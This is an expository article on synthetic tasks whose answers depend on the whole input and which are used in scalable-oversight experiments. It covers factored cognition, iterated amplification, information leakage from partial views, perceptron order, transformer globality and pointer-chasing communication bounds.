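# Synthetic tasks that require information from the whole input

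## What are these tasks, and why do oversight experiments use them?

A synthetic task is a problem that a computer program generates by fixed rules, so the program can also work out the right answer. Researchers who study how people might supervise AI systems use one kind that pairs a long input with a short question. The answer depends on material from different parts of the input, so nobody who sees only one part can be sure of it. The input might be a thousand numbered slips, a pile of ballots or three hundred pages of invented prose. An experimenter splits it among many people, or many copies of a model, and tests whether the group can reach an answer that none of its members could reach alone.

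Such groups matter because people usually judge a piece of work by reading it, and AI systems now produce more than anyone can read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, collect reports from the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher who admits to barely looking at raw code. The field calls the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Much of the writing on it imagines an AI whose work is too clever for the supervisor to follow. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human review long before cleverness does. Their counts from leading open-source AI projects are consistent with this, as code output rose while human review comments per line fell. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs.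 Shipping Code*, similarly find that large gains in writing code shrink at the human steps on the way to a release. Synthetic tasks copy the volume part of the problem, since any child could read one slip or one ballot, but there are too many for one reader.

### Factored cognition

One response is to split up the judging. Factored cognition means solving a hard question by combining small contributions from workers who each know very little of the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, built a project around the idea, and its *Factored Cognition* explains it through a thought experiment. Someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look things up and do some sums, but not to learn a new branch of physics. During those fifteen minutes, this person can hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy is as able as the original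 and also has fifteen minutes, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. If every copy has 100 helpers of its own, the next layer down has 10,000 workers, none of whom has thought for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought wanted to know what such an arrangement could and could not do.

In a talk on the project, Ought (2018) described how to build this with real people. Each worker gets one question and a scratchpad, and can either answer the question or ask sub-questions, which go to other workers. The workers have no other contact. This isolation, together with a short time limit, keeps any worker from building up an understanding of the whole problem, because all progress has to go through written questions and answers. When a text is too long to send, such as a novel, the worker sends a pointer, which is a reference that the recipient can open. A person or model under limits like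 these is a bounded worker, and the part of the input that a bounded worker can see at one time is the window.

Ought also pointed out that workers of this kind can together run any algorithm, since each can carry out one step. If the group fails even though every worker got their own step right, the problem was finding the algorithm, because nobody came up with a good decomposition (a way of splitting the question into sub-questions and combining the answers). This matters for synthetic tasks because their designer usually knows a good decomposition beforehand.

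### Iterated amplification

A tree of workers soon becomes unaffordable. If each worker asks only two sub-questions, thirty levels take more than a billion workers. Iterated amplification is a proposal for getting the tree's answers without paying for the tree, by training a model to imitate them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set it out as a loop between a human expert, H, and a model, X:

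1. H receives a question and thinks of a sub-question that would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. H asks several more in the same way and then answers the original question.
3. X trains on the original question and H's final answer, so that it learns to produce in one go what H and the copies produced together.
4. The improved X replaces the old one as H's helper, and the loop starts again.

At first, X answers at random, and H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns those answers. H can then use X for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, X learns the results, and the range of questions grows. The team only has to do better than X alone. Christiano and colleagues say that ten copies that together do 10% better than one would still provide a useful training signal. If all goes well, the result is a single model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies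 of H. Eight years later, this is still a research proposal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists it among the current approaches to the oversight problem, and Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

The most relevant part of the 2018 paper is a short passage about questions with a very large context. Its example is a hundred-page design document with the question "what are the largest risks when implementing this design?" Answering this directly requires understanding the whole document, but splitting the question up may avoid that requirement. H can ask for the risks in each part of the design without having read any of them, and the helpers can split those questions again until each depends on one isolated fact that someone can look up. H sees small pieces of the document when needed and never the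 whole. Christiano and colleagues present this as a hope ("Hopefully, H can decompose a question"), and an experiment on bounded workers can test when it works.

### A question too big for the workers and easy for the experimenter

Such an experiment needs a task that no single bounded worker can do. If one worker could answer from one window, a right answer from the group would not be evidence about the group. The experiment also needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the workers, to score the group against. These needs are hard to meet together because amplification exists for tasks "beyond human scale", where a person cannot make sense of the material well enough to judge the result, and nobody has an answer key for those tasks. Synthetic tasks can meet both needs because a program that wrote the entire input can answer questions about it exactly, including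 questions that no single worker can answer.

Without such a program, results can be hard to interpret. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from late 2018 in which volunteers took ten-minute turns working on programming problems. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically, and each would have taken one of the players 20 to 90 minutes alone, too long for a single turn. The 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. One chain of 41 players still ended with a one-line bug in the code. The experimenters could not tell whether the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software was to blame, because nobody knew how the problems should be divided, or whether they could be. The designer of a synthetic task knows how it divides, and can change one feature of its structure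 while holding the rest fixed.

Another problem with natural text is that a question that looks as if it needs two passages often needs only one. In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) built a set of search questions from Danish and Polish law, choosing passages that make sense only with a cross-reference. A typical passage lets the police recover costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)", so a reader has to find paragraph 4(1) to know which cases those are. They filtered out questions that a search system could answer without the extra context, but when they checked a random sample by hand, only about 80% of the questions really needed the context and pointed to the right passage. If a program plants the link between passages, a reader may still be able to guess the answer without following it, but there is no doubt about where the link is.

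A program can also produce an answer key for the intermediate steps. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested factored cognition on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with nested arithmetic such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1, partly because such expressions are easy to generate and score. With at least one operation to perform in sequence, GPT-3 got 66% right when it worked step by step and 15% when it had to answer at once. With at least three, it got 17% and 1.6%. Each line of working has a right value, unlike the steps behind an opinion about a design document, so the researchers could count wrong steps as well as wrong answers. The share of wrong steps rose from 34% to 80%. The individual steps had become too hard for the model, so errors accumulating at a constant rate can't explain the lower scores.

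### Three families

Most of the tasks that fit these needs belong to one of three families.

**Pointer chasing** means following a chain in which each item names the next. Researchers also call it k-hop reasoning, where k is the number of steps. For example, suppose eight slips of paper each have a number on the front and another on the back: 1→5, 2→7, 3→6, 4→8, 5→2, 6→4, 7→3, 8→1. Four steps from slip 3 follow the path 3, 6, 4, 8, 1, so the answer is 1. If one worker has slips 1 to 4 and another has slips 5 to 8, the first worker can turn over slip 3 at once and read the 6, but the second worker has slip 6. The path keeps alternating between the two piles, so at every step after the first, one worker has to wait for a number from the other.

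**Aggregation** means computing a count, sum or comparison to which nearly every item contributes. For example, three workers each see three of nine ballots, which read A A B, B A B and A B A. A wins five to four, but the second worker sees a majority for B. If any one of the five A voters had chosen B, B would have won.

**Planted dependencies** are links the designer adds between distant parts of the input, which the answer relies on. For example, a long story might contain three clues about whether Ada, Ben or Cleo stole a ledger, with filler everywhere else. On page 12, a porter recalls that the thief came in with a key to the north door. On page 140, a locksmith mentions that only Ada and Ben ever had one. On page 290, a captain swears that Ada was at sea that night. Together the clues leave only Ben, but if any one is missing, two suspects remain.

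### A long input and a spread-out answer

The inputs in all three families can be as long as the designer likes, but length alone does not make a task hard to divide. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the experimenter inserts one fact, the needle, into a mass of unrelated text and asks a question that the fact answers. If a million-word haystack is split evenly among a thousand workers, one of them finds the needle and reports the answer, the other 999 report nothing, and none of them need to talk to each other. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) attributes the test's popularity to how easily researchers can build and control it. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) calls the plain version largely saturated, meaning that recent models score near the top. According to the same paper, performance still drops sharply when the relevant information is plentiful and scattered, but the studies it cites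 for the drop date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) proposed two terms for aspects of a task's difficulty that input length doesn't measure. Scope is the minimum amount of information needed to solve the task. Dispersion is how hard that information is to find and extract. It increases when the wording obscures the information, when more irrelevant text surrounds it, or when the document repeats it in fewer places.

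Their example is the Wikipedia article on New York City. Asking for the city's population is low in both scope and dispersion, because the answer is one figure in an obvious place. Counting the syllables in the article requires every word, so scope is as high as possible. Dispersion stays low because the syllables are easy to find, even though they are spread over the whole article and the word "dispersion" suggests distance. Asking whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires two separate passages, which raises dispersion. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage is high in both.

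Aggregation tasks, such as the syllables example, have high scope and low dispersion. Goldman and colleagues found that the tasks of highest scope in their survey were all of this artificial sort, such as picking out the most common words in a text. The planted puzzle has low scope and high dispersion. It needs only three sentences out of three hundred pages, and the designer can increase dispersion by adding filler or having the porter and the captain reveal less. Pointer chasing also needs only a few items, one per step, so its scope is low unless the chain is long. Goldman and colleagues count extra hops as added dispersion, which seems right for the slips too, because each one is legible but nobody knows which slip matters next until they have read the one before. Only aggregation literally needs the whole input. The other two families are difficult because the few items they depend on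 lie in different windows, and no worker can tell beforehand which items those are.

These placements are rough. Goldman and colleagues gave no formula for either property and called their chart of existing tests a matter of subjective judgment, so anyone who wants to prove that one window is not enough needs a more exact measure. Few tests in the chart were high in both scope and dispersion. Finding the risks in a hundred-page design is high in both, since they may arise anywhere in the document and nothing marks them as risks. Christiano and colleagues, whose toy problems included chains and sums, acknowledged that their experiments did not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

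The designer of a synthetic task controls exactly which pieces of the input the answer depends on and knows for certain what the answer is. But the task's structure is contrived, so a group that can follow planted links or add up ballots may still be unable to judge a design whose risks nobody has listed in advance.

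## How can one show that no part of the input is enough?

A window is useless for a question if a worker who has read it can guess the answer no better than a worker who has read nothing. Information theory has an exact form of this idea. The mutual information between two quantities, written I(A; B), is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. If Y is the answer and X_W is the text in window W, the strictest condition a task can meet is

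I(X_W; Y) = 0 for every window W that a worker could open.

When this condition holds, reading a window doesn't change the odds of any answer, so even a perfect reasoner can't guess better after reading it. The condition applies to the whole range of inputs the program might generate, because the answer to any single input is fixed. A worker who can open several windows and remember them all counts as having one larger window. If the condition fails, the window has leakage, meaning that seeing it improves the best guess.

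A score can be high even without leakage. If the program makes "yes" the right answer 90% of the time, a worker who reads nothing and always says yes scores 90%. Designers therefore usually balance the answers so that a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

### Parity and secret sharing

The standard example of a task with no leakage is parity. The input is a row of fair coin flips, written as 0s and 1s, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Suppose a worker has seen 999 of 1,000 flips and counted 500 ones. The total is odd if the missing flip is a 1 and even if it is a 0. Both are equally likely, so the worker's guess is right 50% of the time, the same as if the worker had seen no flips. The same is true whichever flip is missing, so any n−1 of n flips give no information about the answer.

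This depends on the flips being fair and independent. If each bit has only a 10% chance of being 1, a worker who lacks one bit can assume it is 0 and get the parity right 90% of the time. In general, if each bit is independently 1 with probability p and m bits are unseen, the best guess is right with probability 1/2 + |1−2p|^m/2. The advantage over chance therefore shrinks quickly as more bits are missing. With p at 10%, a worker missing ten bits is right about 55% of the time, and one missing fifty has an advantage of less than one in a hundred thousand.

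A designer can also start from the answer and build an input that hides it. The method uses XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The XOR of a longer list is its parity. To hide the answer bit 1 in four places, the program flips three coins and gets, say, 0, 1 and 1. Their XOR is 0, so the program sets the fourth bit to 1, which makes the XOR of all four equal the answer. If the answer had been 0, the fourth bit would have been 0. Any three of the four bits are equivalent to three fair coin flips, whether the answer is 0 or 1.

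Cryptographers call this secret sharing and use it to split a key among several people so that none of them can use it alone. For a task designer it means that any answer at all, such as a name or a date, can go into the input one bit at a time with a share in every window. Some versions also let the designer choose how many windows a group needs. To require two, the program picks a line whose height at the vertical axis is the secret, and gives each worker one point on the line. One point is compatible with every height, but any two points fix the line. (The arithmetic has to wrap around at a prime number, like the hours on a clock, to make all heights equally likely.)

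With zero leakage, the baseline is chance, because someone with an incomplete view of the input can only guess. If a group answers twenty parity questions in a row correctly, such a person would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing the same.

### How much ordinary questions leak

For questions about totals, part of the input usually leaks information about the answer, and for simple questions the amount can be calculated. Suppose the election from the previous section has many more ballots, each equally likely to be for A or B. A worker who sees a fraction f of the ballots should guess that whoever leads in that window leads overall. Score each A ballot as +1 and each B ballot as −1. The window's total and the overall total then both closely follow a bell curve, and their correlation is √f. Two such quantities with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,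 so the worker is right with probability of about 1/2 + arcsin(√f)/π. That is 60% for a tenth of the ballots and 75% for half of them. The formula does not depend on the number of ballots, so making the input longer does not reduce the leakage if the windows grow in proportion.

Seeing half the input helps only a little when the task is to count the ones exactly. With 100 fair bits, a worker who has seen none should guess 50, and is right about 8% of the time. A worker who has seen 50 of the bits should guess 25 more than the number of ones they saw. This guess is right only if exactly 25 of the other 50 bits are ones, which happens about 11% of the time.

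How often the best guess is right:

| Share of the bits seen | Parity | Majority of many bits | Exact count of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| A tenth | 50% | 60% | 8% |
| Half | 50% | 75% | 11% |
| Nine tenths | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 99 in 100 | 50% | 97% | 50% |

Half of the input leaks much more about the majority than about the count when leakage is measured by accuracy. The order reverses when it is measured by mutual information, which is about 0.28 bits for the majority and 0.5 bits for the count. The count is more uncertain to begin with, and the half bit narrows the range of likely totals, reducing their standard deviation from 5 to about 3.5. An experimenter who gives credit for near misses would see this leakage in the scores, while one who marks only exact answers would mostly miss it. Requiring zero mutual information avoids the problem, because then seeing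 the window can't improve the expected score under any scoring rule.

For a leaky task, the group's score has to beat the best score possible from a single window, which may be far above chance. A group that gets 75% on majority questions has done no better than one worker who read half the ballots. The designer can calculate this baseline for coin flips, but it is much harder to calculate for a prose puzzle, where the wording may contain hints the designer never noticed.

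### Minsky and Papert's perceptrons

Research on whether small views of an input can settle a question about the whole goes back to the 1960s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied it for the perceptron, a simple pattern-recognising machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had proposed. The input is a picture on a grid of squares, each black or white. A perceptron runs many small tests on the picture, each of which looks at certain squares and returns 0 or 1. It multiplies each result by a fixed weight, adds everything up, and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold. In symbols, with X for the picture, φ for a test, α for its weight and θ for the threshold, the answer is yes if and only if

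Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ.

*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) defines the order of a question as the smallest k for which some perceptron can answer it with tests that each look at no more than k squares. The perceptron can use any number of tests and adds up their results with fixed weights, so order describes what many tests can do together when each covers only a small part of the input.

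Minsky and Papert (1969) give a simple example of order 1 in *Perceptrons*. A seesaw has seven evenly spaced positions, some of which hold a pebble. Each test checks one position, and its weight is the distance from the middle, negative on the left and positive on the right. The seesaw tips to the right if the weights of the occupied positions add up to more than zero. Majority also has order 1, since each test can check one ballot. Recognising a solid convex shape takes order 3 at most, because a perceptron can check that the midpoint of every pair of black squares is also black. Checking whether a picture has exactly M black squares has order 2. If N is the number of black squares, N equals M exactly when −(N−M)² is at least zero, and a perceptron can compute N² by counting pairs.

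Parity has the highest order possible. On a grid of any size, at least one test has to look at every square. The proof uses the fact that rearranging the squares does not change the parity:

1. Because the squares are interchangeable, the weights can be averaged over all rearrangements without changing any verdict. It is enough to consider tests that check whether every square in some set is black, and after averaging, all tests on sets of the same size have the same weight.
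2. The number of sets of j squares that are entirely black depends only on N, and is a polynomial in N of degree j. If no test looks at more than k squares, the whole sum is a polynomial in N of degree at most k.
3. To get parity right, the sum has to be not above the threshold for N = 0, above it for N = 1, not above it for N = 2, and so on up to the full grid, which makes one crossing for every square.
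4. A polynomial of degree k can cross a threshold at most k times, so k must be at least the number of squares.

The closest thing in the book to a window is the diameter-limited perceptron, in which each test covers only a small region of the picture. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine cannot tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. A long figure in two pieces shows why, if its ends are too far apart for any test to cover both. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again, so whether the figure is connected depends on the parity of two bits. If the original figure scores 1 below the threshold, changing the left end has to add more than 1, and only tests near that end can register the change. The same is true of the right end. Changing both ends adds both amounts, so the score ends up more than 1 above the threshold and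 the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

The perceptron still fails if the limit is on the number of squares per test instead of the distance between them. For a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join up, the book reports that some tests for connectedness would each have to look at many hundreds of squares.

Combining two low-order questions can also produce a high-order one. Suppose there are three groups of people of equal size, and each person may raise a hand. Whether group A has more raised hands than group C is a question of order 1, and so is whether group B has more than group C. But the order of the question of whether both are true grows without limit as the groups grow. A machine with a second stage can answer it easily by making the two comparisons and checking that both are true.

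A perceptron is severely restricted because it combines small views of the input in a single sum with fixed weights. Other ways of combining small views do much better. Parity is as hard as possible for a perceptron, but the 1967 paper gives a procedure for it that needs only one bit of memory. The procedure goes through the squares one at a time and remembers only whether the count so far is odd. The paper's procedure for connectedness stores just two positions in the picture, or about 27 bits for 10,000 squares.

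### The globality degree

A modern relative of order concerns learning. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, wanted to know which tasks a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can learn from examples alone. Their measure, the globality degree, is the smallest number k for which some set S of k positions in the input satisfies

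I(X[S], P̂_X; Y) = n^(−O(1)).

Here n is the length of the input, and X[S] is the tokens (the units of text that the model reads) at the positions in S. P̂_X is the histogram of the input, which counts how often each token occurs. The right-hand side means that the information shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, such as 1/n². So the globality degree is the smallest number of tokens that, together with the histogram, give a usable amount of information about the answer. It ignores information that shrinks faster than every such power, whereas the strict condition at the start of this section allows none.

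Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved one direction, that high globality prevents learning, for one family of tasks and under technical assumptions about the network and its training.

Their main example is the cycle task. The input is a list of 2n edges (links between pairs of points) on 2n points. The edges form either two separate rings of n points each or a single ring of 2n points. The task is to decide whether a path connects two given points. In the two-ring case the points lie in different rings, and in the one-ring case they lie on opposite sides, n steps apart.

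Any n−1 edges look the same whether the input is two rings of n points or one ring of 2n points, because it takes n edges to close a small ring or to connect opposite points on the large one. Fewer edges form only separate open paths. For n = 3, the choice is between two triangles and a hexagon. There are 15 ways to pick two of the six edges, and in both arrangements 6 of those pairs share a point and 9 do not. The arrangements differ when three edges are picked. Of the 20 possible triples, 2 form a closed triangle in the first arrangement and 6 form an open path through four points in the hexagon, and neither shape occurs in the other arrangement.

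The globality degree of the cycle task is therefore at least n, or half the edges. The difficulty grows faster than this suggests, because few sets of n edges form a complete ring. With n = 7, only 2 of the 3,432 ways to pick seven edges from two rings give a complete ring.

### Small models and the degree shortcut

Abbe and colleagues designed the cycle task after finding that a more obvious test could be partly solved without the whole input. In that test, they trained a small transformer to tell whether a path led from one point to another in random graphs with 24 points and 24 one-way edges. In half of the cases there was no path, and in the other half the path was one to four steps long. The model reached about 80% accuracy, classifying every connected pair correctly but only about 60% of the unconnected ones.

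The researchers then tested the model on graphs made of small rings, where every point has one edge in and one edge out. Accuracy dropped to 50%, even though some of these graphs needed only two steps, and the model called every pair connected. They traced this to a shortcut based on degree, the number of edges at a point. If the starting point has no edge out, or the destination has no edge in, there cannot be a path. Answering "not connected" in those cases and "connected" in all others gets about 82% on the random graphs without following any paths. In almost all the cases where the model answered "not connected", one of these two conditions held. This match with the rule and the drop in accuracy on rings make a strong case that the model had learned the shortcut rather than an imperfect ability to find paths.

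The cycle task removes this clue and was much harder to learn. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn it for n = 7 (fourteen edges) and above within 100,000 training steps of 512 new graphs each, or more than 51 million examples. For models with 25 and 85 million parameters, the amount of training needed also rose rapidly with n.

These were small models trained from scratch and made to answer immediately, and even their failure depended on the training data. When Abbe and colleagues added smaller rings, from n = 2 upwards, the models began to learn the n = 7 task within the first 30,000 steps. This is consistent with their theory, because easy examples lower the globality degree of the mixture.

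Later work also points to the training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve connectivity when the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its points, is at most 3^L. Training graphs within that limit push the model towards the real algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the model towards the degree shortcut. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when their training graphs were kept within the limit. A ring of fourteen points has a diameter of seven, which is within the limit for two layers. If the result carries over to standard transformers, the model that failed at n = 7 could probably have represented a solution, but training did not find it.

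The shape of the graph also affects how well transformers learn connectivity. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), models reached near-perfect accuracy on grids but generalised poorly on graphs made of separate chains.

Letting the model write down intermediate steps also helps. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to follow the edges from one of the two named points, listing the points it passed, until it reached the other or came back to where it started. Each step then depends on only about three tokens, and the model learned the task easily as n grew. A model trained on paths of six steps failed on paths of twelve, but it could handle them once each new step depended only on the question and the latest position. The researchers had to supply the steps, and their theory predicts that space for notes does not help if nobody teaches the model what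 to write in it. Ought's workers had the same problem, because someone still had to come up with the decomposition.

### The free histogram

The globality degree does not measure whether a window is enough, because it includes the histogram without counting it toward the degree. For a row of bits, the histogram is the number of 0s and 1s, which determines the parity of the whole row, the majority and the exact count. All three therefore count as easy, although parity has zero leakage from any incomplete window.

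This makes sense for transformers, which can average over all their tokens in a single layer. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some standard transformer could learn the parity of all n bits, because the average has only n+1 possible values and the model could memorise the right answer for each. If the task is instead the parity of a fixed subset of k bits, with k at most n/2, the average over all the bits does not help and the globality degree is k.

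A worker who sees only one window does not have the histogram of the whole input. Anyone who had it would not need the window, just as someone who knew each candidate's vote total would not need to look at a ballot. To find out whether windows are enough, the designer has to leave out the histogram and calculate how much information each window gives by itself.

### One window, a few tokens and a whole team

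Three claims about a task are easy to confuse: that one window is not enough, that no small set of tokens is enough, and that no team of workers with one window each can succeed.

In the puzzle about the stolen ledger, a few tokens are enough to find the answer, but no single window is, because the three clues lie too far apart for one window to cover them all. In the cycle task with n = 7, no set of six edges gives any hint of the answer, but a single window is enough, because a worker with an ordinary window can read the whole list of fourteen edges and trace the ring.

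Neither of these claims implies that a team must fail. Suppose a million bits are split evenly among a thousand workers, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. Even 999 of the workers together can do no better than a coin flip. But if each worker reports whether their own count is odd, anyone who collects the thousand one-bit reports can work out the answer. The same is true of a shared secret, where the workers only have to hand over their bits. A group that answers such questions must have combined what its members saw, but doing so takes almost no effort.

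Whether a team can succeed depends on what its members may tell each other and how their reports are combined. Minsky and Papert's perceptron cannot compute parity from small views because it can only add weighted reports and compare the sum with a threshold, while a reader who passes along a single bit can compute it. To prove that a team must fail, or must at least exchange a lot of messages, one has to analyse the communication between its members, since the information in any single window is not enough to prove this.

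## What makes pointer chasing hard to divide?

Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how many bits people must exchange to answer a question when each of them holds part of the input. Only the messages are counted, and each person can think for as long as they like. Pointer chasing became one of the field's standard problems because two people can solve it with very few bits if they can take enough turns, but may have to send a large part of the input if they are one turn short.

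In a table σ, each of n entries points to an entry in the table. Given a starting entry x and a number of steps k, the task is to find σ^k(x), the entry reached after following k pointers. The eight slips from the first section (1→5, 2→7, 3→6, 4→8, 5→2, 6→4, 7→3, 8→1) form such a table, which is also a permutation because no two slips point to the same number. If one worker holds slips 1 to 4 and another holds slips 5 to 8, they can find that σ^4(3) is 1 by taking turns announcing the next number. Each of the four announcements takes three bits, for a total of 12 bits.

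The two workers could also have sent fewer messages. If the second worker sends the numbers on the backs of slips 5 to 8 in one message, the first can trace the whole chain alone. Those four numbers take 12 bits, so with eight slips both methods send the same amount. With a million slips, four short messages take 80 bits, while sending half the table takes 10 million.

### What half the table reveals

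Unlike parity, pointer chasing usually leaks a little. Suppose the table is a single ring of 64 entries in random order, and a worker sees a random 32 of them. A four-step chain uses four entries, and the chance that all four are in view is

32/64 × 31/63 × 30/62 × 29/61 ≈ 5.7%.

In those cases the worker knows the answer for certain. Each further step cuts the share by about half, to 2.6% for five steps and 0.24% for eight.

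When the chain reaches an entry the worker can't see, the worker can still guess better than someone who has seen none of the table. The visible entries link into 32 pieces of the ring, and the chain must continue at the start of one of the other 31, so the worker's best guess is right about one time in 31. A blind guess is right one time in 63, or 1.6% of the time. Counting the chains that stay in view, a worker with half the table answers a four-step question correctly about 9% of the time.

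A designer can remove most of this leakage by choosing how to split the table. The ring of eight slips crosses from one pile to the other at every step, so neither worker sees two links in a row. The version that theorists study always alternates this way. Alice and Bob (the traditional names for the two workers) each hold a table of n entries. Every entry points into the other worker's table, and the chain starts at Alice's entry 1. If the two tables are independent random permutations, neither worker learns anything from their own table about where a two-step chain ends. A longer chain leaks information only because there is a small chance that it returns to an entry it has already used.

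### One round too few

A round is one message from one worker to the other. In the standard version of the problem, the answer is a single bit, such as whether the last entry is odd or even, so announcing it costs almost nothing. If Alice speaks first and they have k rounds, each message names one entry, and the total is O(k log n) bits. (O means at most some constant times the expression, and Ω, below, means at least some constant times it.)

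In the two-step case, the number of bits the workers must send depends on who starts. Suppose Bob's table has a million entries and only Alice knows which one matters. If she starts, she can identify the entry in 20 bits, and Bob replies with one bit for whether it leads to an odd or an even number. If Bob has to start, he must send that bit for every entry to be sure of including the one she needs, which takes a million bits.

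Christos Papadimitriou and Michael Sipser introduced the problem in the early 1980s. According to *Pointer chasing via triangular discrimination* (Yehudayoff, 2016), they proved this two-step result and conjectured that for any fixed number of steps, a protocol with one round too few needs Ω(n) bits. Duris, Galil and Schnitger confirmed the conjecture with a bound of Ω(n/k²), and Nisan and Wigderson raised the bound to Ω(n − k log n) in *Rounds in communication complexity revisited* (1993). These results are all for deterministic protocols, in which the workers make no random choices and must always be right. The bound is close to the best possible, because Alice and Bob can always save the last round by first sending one odd-or-even bit for each entry, about 2n bits in all.

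Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, gives a clean version of the deterministic bound, n/8 bits for any k, with a short proof that removes one round at a time:

1. The worker who speaks first does not know where the chain is. Call an entry predictable if the messages have made some value for it at least twice as likely as chance. If the whole conversation is shorter than n/8 bits, at most a quarter of the entries can become predictable.
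2. The other worker's table determines which entry the chain visits next, and the first message contains no information about that table. At least half of the time, the chain therefore lands on an entry that is still unpredictable.
3. Suppose it does. The first message was then of no use, and deleting it leaves the same problem with one step and one round fewer. The wrong worker again has to speak first.
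4. After k repetitions no rounds are left. Somebody has to state the answer when it depends on an unpredictable entry, and cannot be right in every case.

Workers can do better if they may flip coins and accept a small risk of error. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes Nisan and Wigderson's method for doing this. Alice and Bob use shared coin flips to choose 10n/k positions at random, and each sends the other their table's entries at those positions. They then follow the chain as usual until it reaches one of the shared positions, where the worker whose turn it is can also make the other's next step, which saves a round. With a million entries and a hundred steps, each worker shares 100,000 entries, and the chance that the chain misses all of them is less than one in 30,000. The workers exchange about 4 million bits, compared with the 2,000 they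 would need if they had one more round.

In general, this method takes O((n/k + k) log n) bits, so randomness reduces the communication from about n to about n/k. Over the next three decades, theorists showed that no method does much better. Nisan and Wigderson proved a lower bound of Ω(n/k² − k log n). Yehudayoff proved that when Bob speaks first and there are k rounds, the workers need at least n/(1000k) − k log n bits to be right two thirds of the time. Mao and colleagues removed the subtracted term and got Ω(n/k + k) for k−1 rounds. These last two bounds apply to tables that a program fills in uniformly at random, so they are more useful to a test designer than a worst-case bound, which guarantees only that some hard tables exist. The program might rarely produce one of those tables.

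The number of rounds matters less when the chain is long. Fischer, Oshman and colleagues (2025), in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction*, proved that even with no limit on rounds, Alice and Bob need Ω(k log(n/k)) bits, so no conversation uses far fewer bits than following the chain. With at most k−1 rounds, they need Ω(n/k + k log(n/k)). Once k is larger than √n, or about a thousand steps for a million entries, the second term dominates and losing a round makes little difference. Fischer and colleagues also explain that earlier proofs stopped at √n because, when every entry points to a random place, the chain enters a loop after about √n steps, and Alice and Bob can then reuse earlier messages. On a table of 64 entries, that is on the order of ten steps, so a designer who wants longer chains should use a permutation with large rings.

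These bounds are all weak at the size of a typical experiment. For 64 entries and four steps, Yehudayoff's formula gives a negative number and Viola's gives 8 bits, less than the 24 bits it takes to name four entries. The theorems describe how the required communication grows with the size of the table. At 64 entries, one worker can send its half of the table to the other in 192 bits, or one line of text, so an experimenter who wants the number of rounds to matter has to limit the length of messages or use a much larger table.

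### Many workers and one chain

Oversight experiments usually have more than two workers, and the workers are often copies of a language model. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out what such a group can gain by splitting an input of length N evenly among w agents. They draw the group's work as a graph with one node for each agent at each moment. An arrow leads from a node either to the same agent's next moment, when the agent writes a token for itself, or to another agent, when it sends a token as a message. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer. They measure three costs:

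- Depth is the length of the longest path through the graph. It corresponds to the time that passes before the answer arrives.
- Size is the number of nodes, which is the total amount of computation.
- Communication is the number of nodes that send a message.

Two general results limit what extra agents can achieve. First, a single agent with room for the whole input can simulate any team by doing each member's work in turn, so extra agents cannot reduce size by more than a constant factor. They may reduce depth, but never below size divided by w. Second, if a fixed number of messages is enough no matter how finely the input is divided, then a single agent can solve the task in a fixed number of steps.

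That leaves three possibilities, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found a task for each. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

| Task | Size | Depth | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | w | constant | constant |
| State tracking | N | N/w + log w | w |
| k-hop reasoning | w × k | k | k |

Recall is the needle-in-a-haystack problem, where only the agent that finds the key has anything to report. Splitting the input among agents lets the group handle more text but does not save time, because in this model an agent can find a key in a single step however long its text is. That assumption suits transformers, whose attention can pick out a matching token directly, whereas a person would have to read through the text.

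State tracking means applying a long list of operations in order and reporting the result. The operations come from a fixed set, and any two in a row combine into one. Parity is the simplest example. With 512 bits and 64 agents, each agent first works out the parity of its own eight bits. The agents then combine their results in pairs over six levels. The depth is about 8 + 6 = 14, compared with 512 for one agent working alone. But under any method, every agent has to send a message, because each agent's part can change the answer.

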